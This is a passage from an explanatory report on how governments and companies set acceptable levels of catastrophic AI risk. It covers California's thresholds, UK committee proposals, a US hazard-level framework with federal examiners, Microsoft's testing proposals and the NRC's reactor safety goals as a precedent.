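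The British regulator and California's legislators both use a threshold of about fifty deaths. The British regulator limits the frequency of an accident that large at a single site to 1 in 5,000 a year. California's legislators set no frequency and used the figure only to define which risks companies must address. Large developers must publish a framework describing their own capability thresholds and safeguards, and then follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons for the change, within 30 days.

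A developer can therefore break the law by missing its own strict threshold, but not by setting a loose one. That gives lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. Publishing thresholds creates some pressure the other way, because customers and journalists can see when they change, as they did when Anthropic reworded its threshold for novel weapons. According to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), New York and Illinois have also built their laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. A federal bill, described in *The Frontier Act* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office, repeats California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and refers to "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation".

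### Proposals to move the decision

On 18 November 2026 the British Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said that the government, accountable to Parliament, must ultimately decide which risks society should accept. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in British arrangements. The first is the lack of any definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds, and another is the lack of power to restrict or halt a model's use. The UK AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, which the committee notes does not guarantee action when the institute and a company disagree about safety.

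The MPs also suggest a legal duty on developers to prevent harm. That duty would need the definition the committee found missing. Without it, courts would have to either hold developers liable for every harm or decide case by case what the developer could reasonably have done, which would bring back the ALARP problem. Britain's reach is also limited because American and Chinese companies make most of the advanced models. The committee has asked for evidence on a global convention that Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027.

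In the United States, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of hazard levels, each with required safeguards. The standards agency NIST would set the levels with the Department of Energy's laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies, and publish them within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, with full access to their models and facilities, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors do. Their remit would be national security, excluding content moderation and ordinary business decisions.

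The proposal bases its scale on the Department of Energy's categories for nuclear facilities and on laboratory biosafety levels. Those systems mainly rank how much harm something could do if it escaped, and other rules cover how likely that is. For instance, the Department of Energy sorts facilities largely by how much radioactive material they hold. Hazard levels for AI would therefore be closer to capability thresholds than to a limit on risk. Anthropic had already drawn on biosafety levels for its AI Safety Levels in 2023. The main change would be that the government, instead of the company, decides where each level begins. That would be a real gain in independence, but examiners could not measure a model's abilities as directly as they measure a quantity of plutonium, and six months is very little time to agree on a substitute measure.

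Microsoft, a large developer, has asked for something similar. *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. It proposes limits on autonomous AI research that tighten as the systems become more capable and independent, and a public discussion about whether to put the most dangerous capabilities off-limits altogether. It also proposes that legislators give governments powers in advance to deal with capabilities too consequential to leave to "unilateral private decision-making". These powers would start with demands for information and extend to restrictions on computing power.

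Microsoft wants governments to base safety standards on existing industry practice and to involve company experts from the start. Regulators need that expertise because few people outside the companies have worked with the strongest models. But if regulators adopt the companies' existing thresholds, the companies will have set the acceptable level of risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked in a September letter to the Senate that the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards.

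In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) raised a more practical objection to a different federal proposal. Nobody has agreed how to measure loss of control, AI that improves itself, or even a model's ability to help with weapons and cyberattacks. Under the proposal, a government body would develop the methods later with the companies whose models it would measure. The institute warned that Congress might cancel state laws immediately and leave the country with no working rules until the federal ones were ready.

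A government could state how much harm it will accept without waiting for those methods. The NRC published preliminary safety goals for reactors in 1983, when estimates of reactor risk were still very uncertain, and tested them for two years before adopting a final version in 1986. It used the goals to judge whether its rules were strict enough, and did not make each plant prove it met them. An AI regulator could likewise use a first limit to test whether companies' capability thresholds are plausible, and revise the limit as risk estimates improve.
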